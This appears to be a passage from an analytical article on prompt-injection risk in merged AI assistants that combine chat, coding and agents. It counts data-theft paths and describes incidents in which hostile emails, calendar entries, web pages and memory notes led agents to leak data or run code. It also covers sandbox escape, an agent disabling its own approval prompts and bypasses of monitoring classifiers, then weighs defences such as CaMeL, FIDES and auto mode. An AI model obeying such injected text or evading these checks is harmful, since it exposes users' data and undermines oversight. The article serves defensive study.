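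The 45 is the attack surface multiplied by the reach. The attack surface is the five entry points, and the reach is what an attacker can do after getting in through any of them, which here is nine combinations of a private source and an outward action. In the separate office product, the reach for theft was zero. Even if the model resisted injection as well after the merger as before, each failure could therefore do the user more harm.

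An attacker with 45 possible paths isn't 45 times as likely to succeed, because the same model reads the injected text at the start of every path, and if it ignores the text, they all fail. The extra paths help more when the model has followed the injected instructions but a safeguard blocks the first way of sending data out. Aim Labs faced this with EchoLeak and tried a SharePoint service before finding the Teams service that needed no invitation.

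Real products rarely start with zero paths. EchoLeak worked inside a single office assistant because an image could carry data out. If the imaginary office product had the same unnoticed exit, it would have 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 paths, and the merged app would have 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. By this count, merging would make an existing problem ten times larger rather than create a new one. Closing the image exit would return the separate product to zero paths but leave the merged app with 45.

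The count covers only theft. An attacker can also halve the figures in a report if they have an entry point and the assistant has permission to edit, and a rule against outward actions wouldn't prevent this. A merged app exposes more to this kind of attack, because a hostile web page could lead to changes in a spreadsheet, a calendar or a program.

### Separate products are often connected already

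Users can face the same risk without a super app. If the owner of the imaginary chat assistant connects it to the office assistant's mail, files and calendar, it gains two entry points and three private sources. The count is then 4 × 3 × 1 = 12, the same as if the vendors had merged the two products.

Real connectors have had this effect. In April 2026, almost three months before OpenAI put Codex in the ChatGPT app, PromptArmor reported the Codex leak that began with an ordinary email. The leak needed only a coding agent with a mail plugin. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector could at first only search and read, but on 7 July Anthropic added tools that let Claude send email and change files if a company's administrators agree. Such a connector gives an assistant strangers' mail, private mail and a way to send the private mail out, all through one link between two companies' products.

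Files also connect otherwise unrelated products. A shared report could carry Måløy's instructions from one employee's Copilot to another's, and uninstalling an app wouldn't have prevented that.

Merging products exposes more people to the danger, though the danger can exist without it. Somebody has to set up a connector, and many people never do, whereas a vendor that merges its products gives the combination to everyone who updates. OpenAI's desktop app offers Chat, Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one, although users still choose which accounts to connect.

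Merging the tools also removes a kind of checkpoint: the person who copied information between them. Spataro writes that people used to do each kind of work in a different tool, "and you were the glue holding it all together". He means this as a complaint on the customer's behalf, but the person doing the copying usually took only what they needed and knew whether it had come from a colleague or a stranger.

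In Copilot's Home, a feature called Auto may suggest moving a task from Chat to Cowork, and Copilot transfers it if the user agrees. The user is agreeing to use a more capable tool and may not know that a page Copilot read earlier contained instructions. If the transferred conversation includes that page, text that could only have corrupted a chat answer now reaches an agent that edits files. Claude's newer version doesn't ask the user to choose a mode, so the check has to come later, when Claude asks permission for a particular action.

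Auto also chooses the model, balancing quality, speed and cost, which could affect an attack's chance of success as well as its reach. In the competition attacks that Anthropic published, an attacker with 15 attempts was more than twice as likely to break GPT-5.6 Luna as GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family. Those tests didn't use Copilot, which offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a user who types every request in one box may not know how well the model reading their mail resists attacks.

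### A calendar entry that could run code

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported that text in a Google Calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on a user's computer. The flaw involved Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop app to programs on the computer. In the demonstration, the user asked Claude to check recent events and deal with them. Claude read the hostile entry through its calendar connector, then followed its instructions using an extension that could run commands. The extension had the user's full permissions and no sandbox. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

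The attack needed both parts, because only the calendar connector let strangers put text before Claude and only the extension could run programs. This attack wouldn't show up in the path-counting table, because the attacker didn't need to read anything private first, though code running on the victim's machine could steal plenty of data afterwards.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. It said the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand, because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. The attack did depend on those choices, since a user with a calendar connector but no extension for running commands was safe from it. The demonstration also relied on a very broad request.

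But a user who approves a calendar connector and later an extension for running commands hasn't agreed to let the calendar control the commands. In its reply, Anthropic treats two separate decisions as consent to the combination, which few users would have thought about. The reply is also weaker when a company offers mail, files, a browser and code in one app and lets the model choose among them, because the company can't so easily say that the user combined them.

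Merging the tools also has an advantage, because one company controls most of the path an attack would take and can put a barrier in it. Willison observed that when a user combines tools from several makers, no vendor is well placed to fix the resulting flaw.

Anthropic's later design only partly addresses LayerX's case. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that shell commands and code written by Claude run in an isolated virtual machine, but local plugin servers run directly on the computer, behind a system of permissions. If one of those servers can run commands, the virtual machine doesn't contain it, and the user depends on the permissions.

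LayerX showed that an attack could pass from one tool to another in one app, but didn't measure how often Claude would carry it out. The demonstration supports the claim that adding a powerful tool makes every existing entry point more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about tools that vendors combine, because the user had connected these by hand. Gemini is a closer example of tools combined by the vendor. Nassi and colleagues used a calendar invitation to open a physical window, which worked because Google's central model received text from one specialised agent and could start another.

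### A shared memory carries text between modes

Anthropic's combined memory is the clearest case of two products sharing memory that an attacker can alter. Chat and Cowork in the cloud can each use what Claude learns in the other. The Next Web reports that the feature is on by default for consumers. Members of companies and teams have to turn it on themselves.

Suppose a hostile web page makes Claude save a false note during a chat. In a chat-only product, the note could distort later answers. If chat and agents share a memory, an agent may also read the note a week later while it edits files or handles mail. Rehberger demonstrated planted notes in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one that carries over from Claude's chat to Cowork.

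Claude also now saves topics to memory during a conversation, instead of summarising the conversation at the end. The Next Web points out that the old delay gave users a chance to decide that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. A user who had just read something suspicious could also have used that time to keep the text out of memory.

Shared memory does, however, make a planted note easier to remove. Users can read, edit or delete each topic in a single list, and a correction applies in both chat and Cowork. With separate memories, someone who found a planted note in one might never check the other.

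OpenAI has kept Codex's memory more separate. OpenAI's *Memories* describes it as a local layer that is off by default. A related feature, Chronicle, builds memories from what appears on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that this feature "increases risk to prompt injection attacks from screen content". A web page could give Codex hostile instructions just by being visible. Chronicle can also connect apps that share no account, plugin or folder, because they only need to appear on the user's screen.

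### One login or a separate identity

A merged assistant that works under one login can combine permissions that used to be separate. 9to5Mac notes that Claude's Chrome extension works with websites where the user is already signed in. In November, Anthropic began letting some US subscribers link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Each addition may be sensible on its own, but together they could let an attacker who hijacks one session reach both the user's correspondence and bank balances, unless the vendor keeps access to the two separate.

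Microsoft gave Autopilot its own identity, memory and workspace, which answers part of this objection. An administrator could let the agent read only one project's files, even if its user can open the whole company's. Administrators could also tell from the logs that the agent, not the employee, took an action. In OpenAI's Atlas demonstration, the resignation letter came from the user's own account. If it had come from an account identified as the agent's, the chief executive would probably have checked before acting on it.

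But a separate identity reduces reach only if its permissions are narrower. Herrera says Autopilot's intended tasks include tracking decisions and deadlines, reminding colleagues of commitments, gathering preparation materials and contacting partners. To do much of that, an agent needs access to mail and files, and a way to message people outside the team.

Autopilot may also receive messages from more people than a private assistant would. Colleagues can mention it in Teams and Outlook, and each message enters its context window. If a colleague could get it to open a file that only its owner may read, the agent would repeat the fault in Tymshare's compiler, which let the person asking use the program's permissions. Microsoft can prevent this by checking each requester's permissions. That is straightforward for a direct question, but harder when the agent has combined ten people's messages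 over a month and nobody in particular has asked it to act.

The sandbox around Code is another partial defense. It can stop a faulty or hostile program from damaging the user's computer. But an office worker who builds a dashboard of customer complaints has to give it the complaints, so private data enters the sandbox by design. Sandboxes have also had flaws. The Next Web mentions a July finding that Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac and read credentials outside it.

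### Tasks that an outsider can start

Most of the office attacks, including EchoLeak, had to wait for the victim to ask the assistant something.

With automatic tasks, an attacker may not have to wait for the user to start the agent. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, somebody writes in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a GitHub pull request. The user might have it sort each new email or turn customer messages into a weekly report. A hostile email could then both start the agent and give it instructions, which would make the attack fully zero-click. Cline's maker had a similar setup, in which any new GitHub issue started an agent, and it probably led to the theft of Cline's publishing token.

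The exposure has limits. A user has to create the task, and OpenAI doesn't offer such triggers on its free plan. In large organisations, an administrator must allow them first. The connected apps' permissions and requests for approval still apply. A feature called auto-review has another model examine important actions before they happen. An email might therefore hijack a sorting task but still fail to make it send anything.

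When an agent works overnight, a request for approval pauses the task until the user wakes up. The pause is safe, but users who keep finding unfinished tasks in the morning have a reason to grant wider permissions in advance. A sleeping user also can't notice a strange file or a missing result and stop the agent.

Agents don't need a merged app to run unattended either. Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork in February 2026, five months before it merged Cowork with chat. But a merged app can give such tasks more tools. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can use connected apps and the browser and, on the desktop, can operate the user's computer. In the imaginary app with 45 paths, an outsider who could start a task by email could try one of those paths without waiting for the victim to ask for anything.

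### One patch for everyone, and one flaw for everyone

Merging can also improve security, because a company that maintains one application can repair it once, set one policy and keep one log. By contrast, Plugin4Shell required four makers to repair the same fault separately, and only two had done so by 21 September. Retiring Atlas leaves OpenAI with one fewer browser to repair.

The same problem can occur inside one company. Despite its separate branding, Cowork inherited the weakness that Rehberger had found in Claude's environment for running code. A single fix to the technology they shared could have protected users of both.

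In the imaginary app, each outward action lies on 15 of the 45 paths, so one repair to that action closes all 15. A combined log could also help an investigator connect a web page the assistant read in chat with a file it changed as an agent. OpenAI offers large customers a record of ChatGPT Work's conversations and actions for this kind of oversight. A merged app can also have separate permissions for different uses. For example, a company can let its staff use Work in the cloud while forbidding it or Codex on their laptops.

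When chat, code and agents share one application, one unrepaired flaw can affect more people and data. CoSnitch is a useful test because it affected Microsoft's consumer Copilot but not the business version. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026) reported on 13 August, five days before Varonis published CoSnitch, that Microsoft had begun to combine the two apps, starting with a small group of testers.

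If the merger had come first, the flaw might have spread beyond the consumer product, depending on how much the merged products shared. CoSnitch relied on an undocumented setting that ran a prompt as soon as a page loaded. If consumer and business customers had used the same page and the same code for reading links, one link could have worked on both personal and work accounts. An attacker might then have reached the victim's company mail and files instead of a personal Gmail inbox. If Microsoft had combined only the icon and the web address, and kept the code and servers separate, the flaw would have stayed in the consumer product. Microsoft described most of the changes for business customers as cosmetic, which suggests that the code and servers would have stayed separate, at least at the start.

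The existing separation between the consumer and business products also gave only limited protection. While CoSnitch was unpatched in the consumer product, the business product had SearchLeak, a different flaw that also began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft had to secure two link-handling systems, and it made a mistake in each. One well-tested system would have been safer than those two. But CoSnitch took about eight months to fix, and a flaw like that in a shared system would have left every user exposed for that long.

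Google, by contrast, separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search as part of its changes after GeminiJack, so it evidently saw some risk in what the two shared.

### What experiments have measured

There seems to be no controlled study that compares a merged assistant with separate products. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that change which tools an agent has.

AgentDojo, a 2024 paper, tested a defence on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent decided which tools its task needed before it read any outside data, and then lost access to the others. The attack success rate fell from more than half to less than a tenth. An agent that only has to summarise a message can't transfer money if it has no payment tool, even if it has fallen for the injection. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's goal. Removing spare tools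 couldn't help in those cases, and neither would splitting the product into separate applications, because the one that did the user's task would still have the tools the attacker needed.

This is good evidence that unnecessary tools increase harm. It doesn't show how harm rises with each added tool, because the experiment removed the tools the task didn't need instead of adding tools one at a time. It also doesn't show that merging the applications is worse than using connectors, since both can give an agent the same tools.

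Anthropic's tests in coding, browsers and computer use don't settle the matter either. Success rates differ greatly between those settings, but so do the tasks, the hostile text and the attacker's goals, any of which could explain the difference.

A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and attacks in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent would have mail, code and a browser. In the second, three agents would have one each, and people would carry material between them as they do at work. The third would use separate products joined by the connectors people actually install. The experimenters would record both how often the model obeyed an injection and how much damage followed, because merging might increase the damage without changing how often the model obeys. If the third arrangement did as badly as the first, the merged app would add little danger for people who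 already use connectors, but it would still expose people who had never connected anything.

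## Which defences limit the damage, and what they cost

In the hypothetical application with 45 paths for stealing data, a rule against outward actions once the agent has read something private removed every path. Every injection could still influence the model, but the attacker would gain less from it. Training, filters and similar measures work earlier, by making the model less likely to follow the attacker's text.

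A filter does nothing about an attack it misses, whereas limits on what the assistant can reach still work after the model has followed the injected text. But these limits also get in the way of users' ordinary work, even when there is no attack.

Microsoft's *running openclaw safely* (2026) advises companies to assume that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process malicious input, and to plan for containment and recovery instead of "relying on prevention alone". Microsoft gave a similar warning about prompting in its June post on AI memory.

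### Making injections less likely to work

Model makers teach their models to ignore injections by training them on examples. Users don't have to do anything, and the agent runs as fast as before. But this training relies on new attacks resembling the old ones, and Ye and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that they will.

Training a model to resist injections can make it less useful, though it doesn't have to. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. On a small Llama model, the training methods StruQ and SecAlign stopped every injection in a fixed set, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished fell from 35% to 18% and 24% respectively. On a larger Llama model, the newer Meta SecAlign raised that share from 60% to 78%, largely because the model made fewer syntax errors in its tool calls.

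Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft (2025) lists this technique, called Spotlighting, among its defences. It adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the model uses the marks. In He and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with Spotlighting and 16.9% without it.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. It can miss hostile text that doesn't look hostile, such as the EchoLeak email or the subtler bank transfer at bunq. Filters can also make an agent much less useful. The undefended Gemini agent finished 53 of 92 ordinary tasks. With three different filters, it finished 37, 32 and 30, presumably because they sometimes withheld harmless text that the agent needed.

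#### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most designers of these defences had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep revising their text until it gets through. All 12 failed. Most let through more than 90% of attacks, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. (Two of the 12 were mainly defences against jailbreaks.)

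Every type of defence did badly. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95%, and against Meta SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth 71%.

The risk to an office worker's assistant is lower than 90%, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's Copilot gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

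Adding more filters helps less than it would if the defences failed independently. If they did, and a model obeyed one attack in ten while a filter missed one in ten, only one attack in a hundred should succeed. But an attacker can search for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues still succeeded against several filters combined.

#### What testers have tried since

He and colleagues later used a version of the same attack method to test several existing defences and their own, AttriGuard, which monitors what causes an agent's tool calls. Before each call, AttriGuard runs the model again with the same history, but rewrites outside text as a neutral, third-person report. If the model no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the call.

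An older monitor, MELON, also runs the model again, but replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks finished, of 92 | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases broken by the adaptive attacker |
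|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 16.9% | – |
| PIGuard, a filter | 32 | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a model that deletes injections | 50 | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 50 | 0.3% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 62 | 0% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard did much better than the others, but its designers ran the test, and its 6.6% attack success rate reflects only four successful attacks in 61 cases. It also roughly tripled the time per task. He et al. left out tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, because the document then legitimately determines the action. They also left out attacks that only change what the agent writes, so AttriGuard would not have stopped the false message at bunq.

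Results like these depend heavily on the test. Meta SecAlign let through 96% of attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study but about 25% in He and colleagues'.

### Asking somebody to approve the action

An approval prompt can stop an attack however the injection is worded, as long as the user reads the request and can recognise a bad one. But approving requests takes the user's time and attention. Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal argue in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time".

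People are poor at refusing dangerous permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automatic check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

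The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Still, Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of permission requests. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests people judge better when they see a whole plan than when they see one command at a time.

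#### What auto mode checks

Auto mode uses a classifier to look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Reading and searching files skip this check, according to Anthropic's engineering blog, because they don't change anything. Auto mode also scans tool results for injections and compares actions with what the user asked for. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

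Auto mode relies on the classifier to infer from the session what the user would allow. Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from April 2026, found a significantly higher miss rate on tasks in which the limits of the user's permission were deliberately unclear, particularly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

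Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%.

#### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

The 1,053 testers faced a dangerous command rather than an injection. To test injections, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's Codex, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review.

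A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all 720 fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.4%.

But ten runs of the same scenario may well turn out the same way. If they always did, the test would have only 72 independent results, and the limit would be

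(1 − *p*)⁷² = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4%.

The right limit for attacks of this kind is probably between the two figures. Neither figure covers an attacker who adapts to auto mode, because Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The test also reveals little about how much auto mode added. Without it, the Claude models fell for an average of only 0.09% of attempts, which would be about two in 2,160 across three models. Going from two successes to none could easily be luck. The Codex results are better evidence that an automatic check helps, since OpenAI's version cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. (OpenAI released a new version of its review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.)

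Later in August, according to Willison, Johann Rehberger reported a way round auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. All the figures above come from Claude Code, but an office agent has to check different things, such as whether a supplier has really changed its bank account, and the conversation may not contain the answer.

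### Limiting what an agent can combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* would let an unsupervised email assistant read the whole inbox and draft replies, but not send them. This restriction doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

The exception for supervision weakens the rule. If the supervisor is a tired user clicking "approve", Anthropic's study suggests that most dangerous actions would go ahead. Persistent memory also weakens the rule, which applies to one session at a time. A hostile web page could plant a note in memory that makes a later session unsafe, even if that session reads nothing else from outside. The application would have to treat such notes as untrusted.

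### CaMeL: planning before reading

The Rule of Two restricts which abilities an agent has. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets the agent keep them all but prevents outside text from controlling how it uses them. It builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan and another read outside text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to find the electrician's latest invoice and send it to their accountant.

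1. A "privileged" model sees the request but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that searches the mail, picks out the invoice, looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and sends the file.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves reading outside text, such as deciding which email contains the invoice, a "quarantined" model does it. This model has no tools, and its answer becomes a value in the program.
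4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy and allows or refuses the call.

If the electrician's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The attacker can still influence the values the program uses. The quarantined model might return the wrong file, or the wrong address if the program took the accountant's address from an email. To catch this, a policy can check the records and refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger.

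CaMeL assumes that the request came from the user. In SearchLeak, a link entered the attacker's text as the user's own request. CaMeL wouldn't have stopped this, because its privileged model would have written a program from the attacker's text. It also can't check whether an invoice states the right amount.

#### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the cost "comparatively modest". He et al. found a much larger cost when they ran CaMeL themselves on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

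| Result on AgentDojo | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks finished, with no attack | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| User's tasks finished during attacks | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Average time per task, during one type of attack | 11 seconds | 165 seconds |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but without an attack it finished only 35 of 92 tasks, compared with 53 for the undefended agent. During attacks the two finished about the same number, because the injections often diverted the undefended agent. With Llama, CaMeL finished fewer tasks than the undefended agent whether or not there was an attack. The results without an attack matter more for most users, because they are rarely attacked.

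He and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and they used models that are now old. CaMeL needs a model that can write a good program without seeing the data, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the cost will fall as models improve. But some tasks can't be planned in advance by any model. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to find out why a test fails wants its next step to depend on what it has just read.

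CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing product, because a developer would have to rebuild the software that runs the agent's tool calls (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*).

### FIDES: labels that follow the text

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes but tracks what it has read. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft announced on 20 May 2026 that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its developer toolkit, as an experimental feature.

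Every piece of content gets two labels. One states whether it is trusted or untrusted, and the other whether it is public, private or personal. The context window takes the most restrictive label of anything in it. If *c*(*x*) is the confidentiality of an item *x*, with public = 0, private = 1 and personal = 2, then

*c*(context) = max(*c*(*x*₁), …, *c*(*x*ₙ)).

Each tool has a limit, and the software blocks a call if *c*(context) exceeds it. A tool can also be set not to run if the context contains anything untrusted.

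Microsoft's example for FIDES is an agent that sorts public bug reports. A hostile report makes the agent read a file of passwords and try to post them as a public comment. FIDES allows the read, but reading the file makes the agent's context private, so FIDES blocks the comment. If the report instead tells the agent to overwrite a file, FIDES blocks the write because the report is untrusted. The model doesn't have to notice the attack in either case.

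FIDES depends on developers labelling their data correctly. By default, it treats content from a tool without labels as trusted and public, so an attacker could exploit a forgotten label.

The main drawback is that one stranger's email can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces this problem by storing the email outside the context window and giving the main model only a reference to it. A second model, which has no tools, can then summarise the email, but this requires an extra model call and the agent has to work from the summary instead of the original.

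Developers can also have FIDES ask the user to approve a blocked call. Users would see fewer requests than in a system that requires approval for everything, and each would include the reason for the block. But only about one in six of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, even early in a session.

### Limits on the network and sandboxes

Labels control when an agent may use a tool. A network limit controls where the agent can connect, which matters most for theft.

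According to Willison, Claude's chat app let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so it couldn't put private data in an address it made up. But Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out information about the user, and obtained a name, a home city and an employer. By July 2026, Anthropic had closed this gap by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages. This makes the tool less useful for research, which people do by following links.

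In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a stricter defence called Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. It turns some tools off completely and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The stored copies may be out of date, and they can still contain an injection that distorts the answer.

A limit can also change with the task. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which commands, files and network destinations a request requires before the agent reads any outside content. The user confirms this list, and ordinary software checks every tool call against it.

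ClawGuard stopped every attack in three sets of tests with web pages and local content, including AgentDojo, but the undefended models had already resisted at least 92.8% of them. In a harder test with malicious skills, it raised the share of attacks stopped from 57% to 87%. The user has to get ClawGuard's list right at the start and decide about any action it doesn't cover.

#### Enforcement below the agent

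A sandbox prevents data theft only if it contains nothing worth stealing or if data can't leave it. The attacks on Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork succeeded because private files were inside and could be sent out. Rehberger therefore recommends restricting the sandbox's network access and keeping login keys out of it, and Willison agrees. But a coding agent can't deploy a program without keys, and it can't freely download software with little network access.

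Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It monitors what the agent's programs do, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and compares this with the user's request. Even an agent that has turned off its own approval prompts, as GitHub Copilot could, can't easily turn off Argus. When Argus detects a violation, it stops only the offending program and lets the agent try another way.

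In tests on four models, Argus stopped 61% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and kept about 97% to 98% of the agent's usefulness. The missed attacks show that a check outside the model can fail. Argus can detect that a program is sending a file, but it still has to determine whether the user wanted it sent.

Microsoft is also moving controls into the operating system. In October 2026, it presented a system for containing agents in Windows, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*.

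### Barriers inside a merged application

A merged application could use these methods to separate its parts even if the user sees only one text box. For example, the part that reads web pages could pass only some of what it has read to the part that edits files.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of separation. Its main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw web page or email and returns only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software checks the format, and the worker's context never reaches the main agent.

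Injections did more harm the longer they stayed in the context window. In tasks with four tool calls, an undefended agent followed 60.5% of the injections it read during the first call, but 5.9% of those it read during the third. Separation alone reduced the overall attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The defence did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks in this benchmark. The agent finished 64.4% of them with the defence and 63.5% without it.

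Restricting a worker's output to a fixed form works best for short facts, such as dates, which leave no room for an instruction. A field for "customer's comments" or any summary can still contain one. A worker can also return a false price in the correct form.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents that work together. The coordinating agent treats the other agents' answers as untrusted data, so they can't change its plan. A barrier like this should have prevented the attack on Gemini in which a meeting title passed from the calendar agent to the coordinating agent and caused a window to open.

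Nobody seems to have tested these barriers in a commercial super app. The table shows how they would apply to one and which features users would probably lose.

| Barrier | What it would stop | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat passes only short, checked values to the agent | Hostile text moving from a web page to a tool that edits files | Handing over a whole conversation and asking the agent to continue |
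| No outward action after reading private data | Most thefts by email, link or command | Checking facts online while working on a confidential document |
| No commands or edits after reading outside text | A calendar entry that runs code, or a document that changes a report | Fixing a program directly from a customer's email |
| Saved notes keep the label of their source | Planted notes that steer a later task | Agents acting on facts they remember from documents |
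| Tasks that an email starts can't send or delete anything | Emails that both start an agent and control it | Automatic replies while the user sleeps |

Keeping source labels on saved notes would be one of the less restrictive defences, because an agent could still use notes from the user, such as a preference for brief answers or a project's name. Blocking edits after the agent has read outside text would be much more restrictive, because people want chat, code and agents in one place partly so that they can act directly on what they read.

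A small software company might ask its assistant to read customers' complaints, fix the faults and reply to each customer. This task combines text from strangers, private code and outgoing messages. The company could have workers extract only the product version and error code from each complaint, which would be safe but would leave out the customer's description, often the most useful part. It could instead let the coding agent read the descriptions in a sandbox without keys or network access, but a programmer would have to review the finished changes before they went out. The assistant could then draft the replies from an approved list of fixes, without access to the code. Even with the review, the company would save a lot of work.
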